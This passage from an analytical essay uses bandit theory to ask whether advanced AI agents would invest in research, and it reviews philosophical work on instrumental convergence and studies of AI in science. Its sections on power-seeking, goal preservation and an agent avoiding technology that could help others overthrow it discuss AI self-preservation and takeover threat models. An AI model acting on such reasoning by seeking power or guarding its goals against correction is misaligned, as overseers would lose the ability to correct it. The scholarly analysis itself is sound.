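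The second version may be closer to past experience. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points to evidence that the same research effort produces slower percentage growth as progress accumulates, both in the economy and in computer chips. Whether this would hold for a superintelligent agent is conjecture.

Philosophers have raised a different objection, that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help with a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because robbery would conflict with their other goals. Thorstad is arguing against the prediction that AI systems would seek power, but the objection also applies to the prediction that they would invest in research. In Stuart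 Russell's example, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. An agent that also cared about the patients would count their suffering in C, and would reject that plan while still running other experiments.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow finds that the agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping its present desires, but does not find it more likely than not to promote technological innovation. This result depends heavily on how random desires are defined. If an agent is as likely to dislike a world with better tools as to like it, there is no reason to expect it to build them. Bostrom means tools that are better by the agent's own standards, and gives the example of handloom weavers, who may have had good reason to oppose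 mechanized looms that made their skills obsolete.

Bostrom adds that an agent might avoid developing a technology that could help others overthrow it. In terms of the six questions, developing that technology would be a mistake the agent could not undo.

The theory therefore supports a weaker claim than technological perfection. An agent that maximizes discounted reward will do research if it is patient, has room to improve, and can run trials that sacrifice little reward and don't risk what it already has. This follows from the theory, but it is conjecture that most advanced AI systems would be agents of this kind, or that their methods would stay far enough below the best possible ones for research to remain worthwhile.

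### Could a more intelligent agent skip the experiments?

Even a highly intelligent agent cannot always work out the best method by thinking. If two hypotheses fit all the existing evidence equally well and have equal prior probability, reasoning will not show which is true. The agent needs an observation that one of them predicts and the other does not.

Intelligence helps an agent choose which observation to make. Suppose one of 100 compounds works and each test takes a week. Testing them in random order takes 50.5 weeks on average. An agent that could rule out 90 of them from the literature would need only 5.5 weeks on average, but it would still have to run tests to find the right one among the remaining ten.

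The same agent might also run tests faster or draw more general conclusions from each one. All three abilities make research more productive, but the agent would still need to do it. Simulations can replace some laboratory work, though their accuracy depends on earlier observations. The ability to recognize promising experiments also comes largely from experience in the field, so an agent entering a new field would have to develop it there.

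Better judgment therefore gives an agent more reason to do research at first. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 50% lifts the index at γ = 0.9 from 0.53 to 0.91, so even a fairly impatient agent would run the trial. But as the chance approaches 100%, the learning premium disappears, because the agent would adopt the method without testing it. How close an agent could get to that point by reasoning alone probably varies a great deal between fields, and nobody knows how few experiments a superintelligent agent would need.

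### If the agent might drop its goal

Research pays off later, so it is worth less to an agent that may by then have stopped caring about the result. Bostrom expects agents to prevent such changes in their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that agents are rationally required to do so. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. Until it abandons the goal, it has not yet failed, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

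In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says she makes her mistake on the first day, when she chooses not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall. Others objected that the paper's argument applies only to agents that judge each moment by the goal they have at that moment. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal would count the unpainted wall as a loss.

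Southan answered that the argument does not assume either kind of agent. It claims only that dropping a goal would not be instrumentally irrational, not that agents will do so. Southan also agreed that "timing problem" is no longer a good name, since a supervisor's comments had led to an argument that relies less on timing. The remaining dispute is largely about whether having a goal includes wanting it to be achieved after one has stopped having it.

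For agents in bandit theory, the answer is yes by definition, because they value every future round by the rewards they care about now. They would therefore treat losing the goal as bad. Real AI systems may not work like this, so the objection is relevant to predictions about them.

The objection is about goal preservation and leaves the case for research mostly intact, affecting it mainly through the discount factor. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.999 has a 1% chance per round of losing its goal, and nothing it does after that serves the old goal. Its effective γ falls to 0.989, and its effective horizon falls from 1,000 rounds to 91. The index of the 10% long shot falls from 0.99 to 0.91, which still justifies the trial for most agents with room to improve.

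### What AI is changing in science

Studies of how scientists use AI suggest that some of the six answers are changing, most clearly the one about the supply of promising ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT, and found that academics exploring new directions often asked it what to investigate.

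Some of the suggestions have been good. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the system's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because if two of the five drugs worked, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time. The company also chose which case to report.

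Some parts of a trial have sped up more than others. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. They also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Reading, coding and analysis take less time, but Google DeepMind points out that even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow.

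Suppose the patient agent with the poor method has a version of the long shot that takes 30 rounds of planning and 70 rounds of laboratory work, without interrupting production. The project is worth 2.6 before costs. Eliminating the planning time would raise this to 3.5. Eliminating the laboratory time instead would raise it to 5.2, and doubling the chance of success at the same speed would raise it to 5.1. AI that mainly speeds up planning may therefore help research less than AI that also picks better experiments.

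Recognizing a good result has become much easier in mathematics and some of computer science, where a program can check a formal proof or run the code. In other fields, AI can make it harder, because one invented claim can invalidate a long report. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues wanted more help checking AI output, and those studied by Liao and colleagues asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests.

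None of these studies measures how patient an AI agent would be, how good its present methods are, or whether it could undo its mistakes. They also describe people who use AI but still decide which experiments to fund.

Jones calculated how much the slow steps could hold back progress, using a model in which every research task is needed and strength in one only partly makes up for weakness in another. In one example, a third of research spending goes to machines and other non-labor inputs, and the rest goes to people. If AI became infinitely good at half of the non-labor tasks and took over nothing else, progress would speed up by only 44%. If infinitely productive machines did all the non-labor tasks and a quarter of the human ones, progress would be four times as fast. If they did 90% of the human tasks as well as all the non-labor ones, it would be 225 times as fast. These figures depend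 on how strong the bottlenecks are, which Jones assumed rather than estimated from data.

Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest gains in fields where most of the work is running experiments. A goal-directed AI might likewise start with research on its own software, where trials are quick and it can usually reverse a bad change. This is conjecture, and a patient enough agent might instead start by building faster laboratories.
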